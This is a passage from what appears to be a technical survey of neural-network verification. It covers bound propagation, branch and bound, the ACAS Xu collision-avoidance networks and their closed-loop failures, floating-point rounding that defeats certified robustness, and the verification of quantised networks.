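for any slope α between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the two neurons output at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These add up to exactly 1, whatever x is. In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and substitutes such lines backwards, one layer at a time, until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs.

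Linear bounds fail on the network that does return its input, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), if the property is that the output never exceeds the input. The upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second show that the output minus the input is at most

(x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x

The best slope, α = 1/2, gives an upper limit of 1/2, although the true difference is always 0. Proving this property therefore requires a split at x = 0, after which the difference comes out as exactly 0 in both halves.

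### Branch and bound

Branch and bound alternates between computing bounds and splitting wherever they are too loose. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presents this procedure as a general framework that includes Reluplex and several other verifiers as special cases. The verifier first adds a final layer to the network, so that the property becomes "the single output is positive for every input in X". For the property "y is at most 1.1", the new output is 1.1 − y.

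The verifier then keeps a list of unsettled pieces of the problem, initially just X. It takes a piece, splits it in two and computes a lower bound on the output in each half. If the bound is positive, the property holds throughout that half, so the verifier discards it. Otherwise the half goes on the list. The verifier also runs the network on individual inputs in each piece. If any input gives a negative output, it is a counterexample and the search ends. If the list becomes empty, the property holds on all of X.

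Most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation in this way, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). If a good bound lets a verifier discard a piece after fixing only 20 of 300 ReLUs, it can eliminate up to 2²⁸⁰ patterns without examining any of them.

A verifier can compute tight bounds slowly or looser bounds quickly. Earlier verifiers solved a linear program for each piece. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced this with bound propagation on a graphics processor. On one set of image-recognition problems, with the same rule for choosing splits, the older method averaged about 1,000 pieces in 2,368 seconds, while Beta-CROWN averaged about 510,000 pieces in 226 seconds and ran out of time on far fewer problems.

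This required fixing a weakness in CROWN. Splitting on a neuron adds an inequality that the inputs must satisfy, and plain CROWN ignores it. In the earlier example of the network that returns its input, with every slope α fixed at 0, the verifier can split on both neurons and reach the case in which both are off. The output is then 0, so the output minus the input is −x. Both neurons are off only at x = 0, where this difference is 0, but plain CROWN bounds it over the whole range from −1 to 1 and can only show that it is at most 1. The property remains unproved, and no ReLUs are left to split.

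Beta-CROWN multiplies each ignored inequality by a number β that is at least 0 and adds it to the bound. In this case the second neuron is off, so x is at least 0, and adding βx to −x can only increase it. Any upper bound on −x + βx is therefore also an upper bound on −x. With β = 1 the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which proves the property. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β (and α) by gradient ascent and stop at any step without losing soundness. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is complete. It is incomplete with plain CROWN, which can't detect when a case contains no inputs.

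The same inequalities can shrink the range of inputs. If a split requires x ≥ 0, the verifier can narrow the interval [−1, 1] to [0, 1] and recompute every neuron's limits over it. In *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), this takes about 0.3 seconds per piece on an example network where full bound propagation can take 10 seconds. In some cases it reduced the number of pieces by 96%.

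The tool α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It won the yearly verification contest in 2021 and 2025, and Ladner and colleagues report that it came first again in 2026, among 13 tools. It handles transformers and smooth activation functions as well as ReLU networks.

### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

A verifier can split the range of an input or the state of a neuron. In the one-input examples, both cut the range at x = 0, but with more inputs they differ. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) switches between off and on at the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. Splitting on the neuron cuts along that line, while splitting on inputs makes only vertical and horizontal cuts, so some boxes always straddle the diagonal.

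Input splitting is simple because every piece remains a box, and bound propagation works well on boxes. It also works for any activation function. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts this with splitting on neurons, which gives a complete verifier for ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions but not for smooth ones such as tanh, because half of a tanh curve is still curved. The paper also notes that input splitting scales badly with the number of inputs, which is its main drawback. Halving the range of each of five aircraft inputs gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for the 784 pixels in a small image gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), splitting on neurons is far more efficient for networks with many inputs.

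Input splitting can also go on forever. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and a verifier uses plain intervals to check that the output never exceeds the input. On a box of width w, the input and output lie in the same interval, so the calculation shows only that the output exceeds the input by at most w. This limit shrinks with the box but never reaches 0, so 200 boxes are enough to prove the property with a margin of 0.01, but no number of boxes can prove it without a margin. Splitting on the network's two neurons and using linear bounds proves it immediately, even with no margin.

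The order of the splits also matters, and a verifier saves the most work by choosing a neuron whose two cases both have much tighter bounds than the original piece. Wang and colleagues tried two rules. One estimates the improvement from a formula, and the other computes the actual bounds for a few promising candidates. On the image problems mentioned above, the second rule reduced the average number of pieces from about 510,000 to 208,000. *Learning to Split* (2025) replaces the fixed rule with one trained by reinforcement learning.

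The verifier must also choose which piece to examine next, the subject of *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). In plain branch and bound, the order can't shorten a proof that the property holds, because the verifier has to settle every piece anyway. When the property is false, the order can greatly change the search time, because the search ends at the first counterexample.

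### Mixed-integer programs and exact output sets

Another family of verifiers gives the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding that gives each ReLU a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. With b and f for the values before and after the ReLU, and l and u for the limits on b, the constraints are

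f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ uδ, f ≤ b − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces f to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces f to equal b. The optimiser then runs its own branch and bound on the δ variables. If it lets δ take fractional values while computing bounds, looser limits l and u allow larger errors.

Katz and colleagues tried this approach with the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple aircraft queries. Gurobi quickly solved the three that needed no case splitting but failed to solve the other five within four hours, while Reluplex solved all eight. The comparison may be unfair to mixed-integer programming, because the encoding used one very large constant in place of the limits l and u. The approach is still in use. According to a description included by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN applies mixed-integer programming to smaller networks, with limits from its own bound propagation.

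The third family computes the exact set of possible outputs. The tool nnenum, from Stony Brook University, can start with the set of all permitted inputs and push it through the network one neuron at a time. If a neuron is on for the whole set, nothing changes. If it is off for the whole set, its value becomes 0. If it is on for some inputs and off for others, the tool splits the set in two and continues with each part separately. For the absolute-value network, the interval from −1 to 1 is split into two intervals, each of which produces outputs from 0 to 1.

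At the end, the tool checks one set of outputs against the property for each activation pattern that occurs. It spends no time on the final outputs of patterns that don't occur, and the result has no approximation error. But it has to follow every pattern that does occur, even when one rough bound would prove the property for all of them. In Ladner and colleagues' results for 2026, nnenum placed 11th.

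### Why the search must end, and why that says little about time

The search is complete, meaning that it always ends with either a counterexample or a proof. Each split fixes one ReLU as active or inactive throughout a piece, so a network with n ReLUs allows at most n splits in a chain. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear on that piece, and a linear program gives the exact answer. There are at most 2ⁿ such pieces, so the search must finish. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, which most verifiers, including Reluplex, give up for speed.

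The argument holds however loose the bounds are. A verifier with very loose bounds would be just as complete as α,β-CROWN, but it might have to visit all 2ⁿ ends. For an ACAS Xu network, at a million linear programs a second, that would take about 6 × 10⁷⁶ years. Modern verifiers perform well only when they discard most pieces early, and no theorem guarantees that they will do so on a given network. Two networks of the same size can take very different times to verify if one has tighter bounds or satisfies the property by a wider margin.

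A complete verifier that runs out of time may still prove a weaker result. Wang and colleagues note that the lowest bound among the pieces examined so far holds for the whole problem, so a search that stops before proving that an output stays above 0 may still prove that it stays above −0.1.

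## What has been proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex for a system of 45 small networks that tell an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Other groups adopted these networks as a standard test for their verifiers, so there are now nearly ten years of results about them.

### The system

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer design that aims to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks replace ACAS Xu's precomputed table of more than 2 GB and together take up less than 3 MB.

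Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total, and about 13,300 weights and constants. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3 degrees a second. The chosen advisory is the one with the lowest score, unlike in Jia and Rinard's networks.

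There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds). In Katz and colleagues' notation, N₁,₁ is the network for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a time of 0 seconds.

These networks are an early research prototype and have not been certified. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) cites performance standards for ACAS Xu published by RTCA, an American aviation standards body, but those standards apply to the system and do not certify these networks. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues were still proposing a way to certify neural versions.

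### Ten properties and the 2017 results

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to check that the networks don't order unnecessary turns, don't give inconsistent advice within a region, and don't order strong turns when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time.

Properties 1 and 2 concern an intruder that is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the aircraft. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Property 2 requires that this score not be the highest of the five, so that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and forbids "clear of conflict".

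| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds on 41, 4 timeouts | 394,517 |
| 2 | Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 | Holds on 1, violated on 35 | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds on all | 28,156 |
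| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds on all | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 40,102 |
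| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 19,944 |

Reluplex's running times add up to about ten days, not counting the five timeouts. Property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which Reluplex proved it. Property 9 took nearly 28 hours. Jia and Rinard checked the same property on their own rounded networks in 0.002 seconds.

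The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 instead led people to reconsider the property, and Katz and colleagues report that these violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may receive another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

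A counterexample also doesn't show how common violations are. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) computes a lower bound on the share of inputs that violate a property. For property 2 on one of the networks, the bound is 2.35%. The paper also reports that 34 networks violate property 2, one fewer than Katz and colleagues found, and doesn't explain the difference.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, they proved that changing the input values by up to 0.1 each never alters the advisory. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 can alter it, but changes of up to 0.025 can't. They could prove robustness for all inputs together only on smaller networks, because such a proof requires two copies of the network and therefore twice as many ReLUs.

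### From ten days to a few minutes

ReluVal (2018) and nnenum (2020) were two of the faster verifiers that followed. ReluVal replaced the simplex solver with intervals that record how each neuron depends on the inputs.

By 2026, these problems were easy for the best tools. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, each tool had 116 seconds for each of 186 pairs of a network and a property. Three tools settled every pair, each finding that the property holds for 139 and is violated for 47. The three tools were α,β-CROWN, the French tool PyRAT, and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

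The detailed results identify the problems only by number, but the first 45 appear to be property 1 on each network in turn. The property holds in all 45 cases, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds per case, 73 seconds in total, excluding about 7.5 seconds of start-up for each. It ran on a graphics processor, so part of the speed-up comes from hardware. The 2026 version of nnenum proved the same 45 cases in about eight minutes on 64 virtual CPUs, without a graphics processor.

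About half of the pairs can be settled without a complete verifier. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN's bounds, first in their plain form and then with optimised slopes. It never splits the problem into cases, but it settled 92 of the 186 pairs, including 38 of the 47 violations. Another tool, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, which can't prove anything. It returned "holds" for 115 pairs and was right every time. The contest gave these verdicts the same points as proofs.

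Katz and colleagues' 2017 table covers 171 of the 186 pairs. The contest adds the remaining 15 by checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Nine of the 15 are property 2 on the networks for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The other six are properties 3 and 4 on three of those networks, the ones used for encounters in which the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more.

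The contest's 47 violations therefore can't all be counted as faults. If the problems are in network order, five of the nine new pairs for property 2 are violations. Bias towards the previous advisory can't justify these, because that advisory was "clear of conflict". If the 2017 verdicts are right, the remaining six new violations must come from property 7 and the six new pairs for properties 3 and 4, so at least five of them concern properties 3 and 4. For those two properties, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice, since an intruder that appears to be dead ahead will pass far above or below.

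The 2026 contest also introduced two sets of 50 problems based on ACAS Xu, written in a new file format that can express comparisons between two runs or two networks. Every property in one set was false. Its name suggests that it tests whether outputs rise or fall consistently with an input. In the second set, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found counterexamples to the other four.

### How much the ten properties cover

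The formal properties are much narrower than their descriptions. Under Property 6, N₁,₁ must advise "clear of conflict" only if the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees off the aircraft's nose, and on a heading within 0.3 degrees of the opposite of the aircraft's own, although the property's description suggests that distance alone is enough. If both aircraft fly straight, an intruder that meets these conditions either is already moving away or will pass at least 7,700 feet to the side.

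Properties 5 and 6 are the only ones that determine which advisory N₁,₁ gives. Together they cover about 0.05% of its input range by volume, and property 6 accounts for nearly all of that. For nearly all inputs, then, the proofs do not establish which advisory the network gives. Volume is a crude measure, though, because some encounters matter far more than others.

Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the range, and in that part the advisory hardly matters. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, and the aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will pass within 0.93 seconds. A strong turn would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, one is already inevitable. A network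 that issued no alert before this point could still satisfy property 3.

Proving more properties would cover more inputs, but each property would still concern a single decision. An aircraft receives a new advisory every second, and each turn it makes changes the next input. Whether it avoids a collision depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves in response. Researchers call the controller and aircraft together a closed loop.

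### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop is safe for all starting positions and speeds in the system's operating range. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions are much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these assumptions.

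Like Jia and Rinard, they round values to a grid, but they round the physical state (relative position, heading and speeds) instead of the networks' inputs. They work backwards from collisions to reduce the number of cases.

Their first attempt divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The number comes from 4 squares of position, 11 ranges for the aircraft's speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 headings, 5 final advisories, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft are flying at the same altitude or losing vertical separation. For each group, the method repeats these steps:

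1. It calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn that the final advisory ordered.
2. It covers that region with grid cells and runs the networks on each cell, once for each of the five advisories that might have come before.
3. It keeps a cell only if a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision, then goes back another second.

If the search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. If no cells remain for any group, the rounded system is safe.

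A collision in the rounded system might not happen in the original one, so Bak and Tran replay each encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran halve the grid spacing and try again. They prove that this process eventually either finds a real collision or establishes that the rounded system is safe, though a safety proof for the rounded system doesn't carry over to the original.

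### Collisions with the original networks

The method found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network output a turn command as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way, and the two came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this.

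A second collision is more worrying because the system caused it. An intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft flew at 114 feet per second. The starting state that Bak and Tran list implies that they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. But when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, N₁,₁ output a weak right turn. Further right turns brought the aircraft into the intruder's path, and the separation fell to 254 feet.

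N₁,₁ satisfies properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the five that Katz and colleagues set for it. These proofs do not rule out the collision because none of the five properties covers an intruder overtaking at this angle.

In another case the intruder was much slower, at 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably led to the collision.

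Their example with a fast aircraft is less certain. The aircraft flew at 964 feet per second and was 498.5 feet horizontally from the intruder when they reached the same altitude, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as one of the nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost, but Bak and Tran list 50, and the network changes in their record of the encounter fit 50. If 40 is correct, Bak and Tran used the wrong network for about ten seconds, which could easily change the separation by a few feet. The other three collisions involved aircraft at the same altitude, so this discrepancy doesn't affect them.

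Random simulation rarely finds such collisions. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000. For encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, they found one collision in about 21 million. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 390 feet per second.

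These rates are not estimates of the risk in real airspace, because Bak and Tran made every combination of speeds and angles equally likely in their simulations. They also did not run the table on the same encounters, so it is unclear whether the fault is in the networks or in the table that the networks approximate.

### Safety proofs under narrower conditions

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. This time they proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres an hour, close to the speed of sound, so the proof is of little use for most unmanned aircraft.

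The method also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can cover more than 2,000 feet between checks, and the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could in principle pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to every moment but would enlarge the sets of states.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe at one pair of lower speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. This took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours. An earlier proof for HorizontalCAS, the simplified system on which Jia and Rinard based their table, had taken 227 processor-hours at the same speeds with smaller networks. However, the earlier method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out.

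### Deriving the property from the aircraft's motion

Another approach is to choose a single-decision property strong enough to guarantee safety over a whole encounter. Katz and colleagues had a similar idea in 2017, and proposed combining Reluplex with existing work on the regions in which an ACAS X controller can't cause a collision.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) develops this idea and applies it to networks that give climb and descent advisories. It starts from an earlier proof about the aircraft's motion, which establishes a set of safe actions for each state. If the controller always chooses one of these actions, the aircraft will never collide, however long the encounter lasts. A verifier then only has to prove that the network always chooses a safe action, without simulating the aircraft's motion.

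The guarantee has no time limit, but it depends on the model of motion in the earlier proof. If a real intruder manoeuvres in a way that the model excludes, the network may satisfy the property and still fail to prevent a collision.

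## Rounding, quantised networks and errors in verifiers

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks depend on a model of the network as well as a model of the aircraft. Most complete verifiers model the network as computing with real numbers, but a computer running the network rounds nearly every result. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, and it may contain bugs.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

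Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. The order of addition then matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

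Suppose a neuron computes this sum and a property requires the result to be positive. The property holds in real arithmetic, but on a computer it holds for only one of the two orders of addition. Software libraries choose the order for speed, so it can vary between processors.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. Their rounding errors are usually tiny, so they change an answer only when two scores are almost equal, but someone who looks for these near-ties can find them.

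### Certified images that a network gets wrong

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this for two small image classifiers, one trained on MNIST digits and the other on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes local robustness as a mixed-integer program. It had to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.1 for the digits, or 2/255 for the photographs, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

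Their search has three steps:

1. Take a test image that the verifier certifies as robust and dim it until the verdict is about to change. They aimed to find this point to within one ten-millionth of the original brightness.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, keeping those that bring the network closer still, for up to 1,000 rounds.

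The random changes hardly affect the exact output, but they alter the rounding errors unpredictably. If one of them makes the computed output violate a property that the verifier declared proved, the result is a counterexample.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the same network.

| Implementation | Failures on 32 digits | Failures on 32 photographs |
|---|---|---|
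| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, standard library method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these successes, 32 used the Winograd method, a faster way of computing image filters that makes larger rounding errors. In 18 cases the network already misclassified the image from the second step, before any random changes. Jia and Rinard constructed the images to lie at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these figures don't show how often certified networks fail in ordinary use.

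Looser bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN, the incomplete method based on linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to fool CROWN as well. It contains a neuron whose bias cancels its largest possible input, so in real arithmetic the neuron always outputs 0. The network's two scores are this neuron's output and the constant 10⁻⁷. CROWN proves that the first score is always 0 and concludes that the second class always wins. When the network runs, rounding can lift the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷, and they found inputs that did this on all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by ten million in a later layer would make the wrong answer look confident.

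Jia and Rinard reject one proposed fix for rounding errors, which is to verify robustness to changes of 0.1 but claim it only for 0.09999. They do so because the gap is not guaranteed to be large enough, and whoever supplies the network may be able to make its rounding errors larger.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Some certifiers leave a much wider safety margin. Let m(x) be the amount by which the winning score at input x exceeds a rival score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast m can change: moving the input by a distance d changes m by at most Ld. The network is therefore robust at x, for changes of size up to ε, if

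m(x) > Lε

for every rival. One value of L has to cover the whole input space, so it usually overstates the change near any particular input. This leaves slack that might absorb the rounding errors.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that had been formally proved correct and computed with exact fractions, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found certified inputs that the network did not classify robustly, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search found no failures when the original and changed images both had to have 8-bit pixels and the change could be as large as in the usual tests.

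Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the addition rounds away much of the detail in the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within the usual distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

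No larger value of L would solve this. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that runs has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray's certifier keeps the constant for the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate allowance D:

m(x) > Lε + D

D covers the rounding errors at x and at every input within ε of it. The method also checks that no intermediate value can grow too large for the format.

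The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. The allowance for rounding eliminated few certificates on most models. It eliminated more on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment tightened D enough to recover most of them. In the same tests, ERAN's GPUPoly, an older tool that also allows for rounding, lost most of its 32-bit certificates on most of the models because its allowances were so large. Murray's guarantee covers fully connected networks with activation functions, such as ReLU, that add no rounding of their own.

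Any such guarantee depends on how the network is run. An allowance for rounding error in ordinary sums may be too small if the network uses the Winograd method or runs on a chip that uses 16-bit numbers. The developers of PyRAT, one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu problem in 2026, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor. They make no such claim for graphics processors, but the machine they chose for the contest had one.

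### Removing the uncertainty with whole numbers

Rounding isn't a problem if it always gives the same known result. Jia and Rinard describe one way to ensure this. Suppose every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16. Each exact sum is then a multiple of 1/256, or about 0.004. If the computed sum is off by less than 0.001, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact value on any device.

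Quantised networks go further and compute with small whole numbers throughout. Engineers use them mainly because they are cheap to run; Tesla designed one generation of its driving computer for 8-bit networks. In the version that Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe, a neuron first computes a weighted sum s of whole numbers and then outputs

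y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, ⌊s/2ᵏ⌋))

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With N = 4 and k = 2, a sum of 27 gives 6, a sum of 70 gives the maximum of 15, and any negative sum gives 0. The order of addition has no effect on whole numbers, so every correct implementation returns the same output.

A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to its quantised version. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work that built a network that satisfies a specification at one precision but violates it at another, and that found similar discrepancies in networks used in practice. The usual complete verifiers are also poorly suited to quantised networks, because an ordinary ReLU has two linear pieces, while the neuron above has 16 flat steps, and the number of steps doubles with every extra bit.

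### Translating a network into logic

Researchers translate the network's whole calculation into logic. A SAT solver takes a formula about true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. To verify a network, a program writes a formula whose variables represent the bits of the input and outputs. The formula is satisfied exactly when the input is permitted, the network produces those outputs from it, and the property fails. A solution is therefore a counterexample, correct to the last bit. If there is no solution, the property holds for the network exactly as it runs.

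The encoding handles addition one binary digit at a time, much as a hardware circuit does. Each output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the incoming carry are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. An SMT solver accepts whole additions and multiplications of bit strings, which saves writing out every digit by hand. It can simplify the formula before translating it into individual bits.

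The translation is simplest for binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A neuron with five inputs and no bias therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least three inputs match their weights, a condition a SAT solver can handle directly. Henzinger and colleagues credit two groups with verifying binarised networks of decent size this way by 2018, but note that such networks were uncommon in practice.

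Their own method is for networks with more bits. They checked the local robustness of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic. They allowed each pixel to change by up to one, two, three or four levels, which gives far too many images to enumerate. The table gives the share of problems that their method and an earlier SMT encoding each solved with the same SAT solver.

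| Largest change per pixel | Digits, earlier | Digits, new | Clothing, earlier | Clothing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

The median time for a solved digit problem fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. The new method uses interval bounds to find each neuron's possible range before writing the formula. If a neuron can never reach its maximum, for example, the formula can omit the maximum. Without this simplification, the method solved 88 of the digit problems instead of 318. Two other improvements, which used fewer bits per variable and reused repeated multiplications, each added at most three solved problems. So nearly all of the gain came from bound propagation, the same technique that makes verifiers for real-valued networks fast.

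Larger binarised networks are still difficult for general-purpose verifiers. The 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues describe included 45 robustness problems, each with an eight-minute limit, on three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each, nearly all binary. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the problems and Vibecheck to 22, but no tool proved robustness on any of them.

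### A finite domain can still be hard

Verification is no easier in the worst case when every number comes from a finite set. The translation of 3-SAT formulas used to prove verification NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks needs only the constants 0, ½ and 1, which any useful format represents exactly. It turns a formula with 100 variables into a network with 100 inputs. Even if each input is a single bit, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations, too many to run. Single-bit inputs also make the translation simpler, because they can't take fractional values.

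*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows how the complexity of verifying a quantised network depends on how the property and the network are specified. Linear inequalities are enough to express most properties, including those for ACAS Xu. Bit-vector formulas can also refer to single bits, as in "the last digits of the two outputs are equal". The network's weights may already be in the finite format, or the problem may consist of an exact network and a separate instruction such as "run this with 16 bits".

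| Setting | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate format, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate format, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate format, floating-point with any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

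PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. NEXPTIME also allows problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check.

The harder entries arise because it takes only a few characters to specify inputs of 1,000,000 bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Henzinger and colleagues used this to prove PSPACE-hardness by packing a whole table of true and false values into one number.

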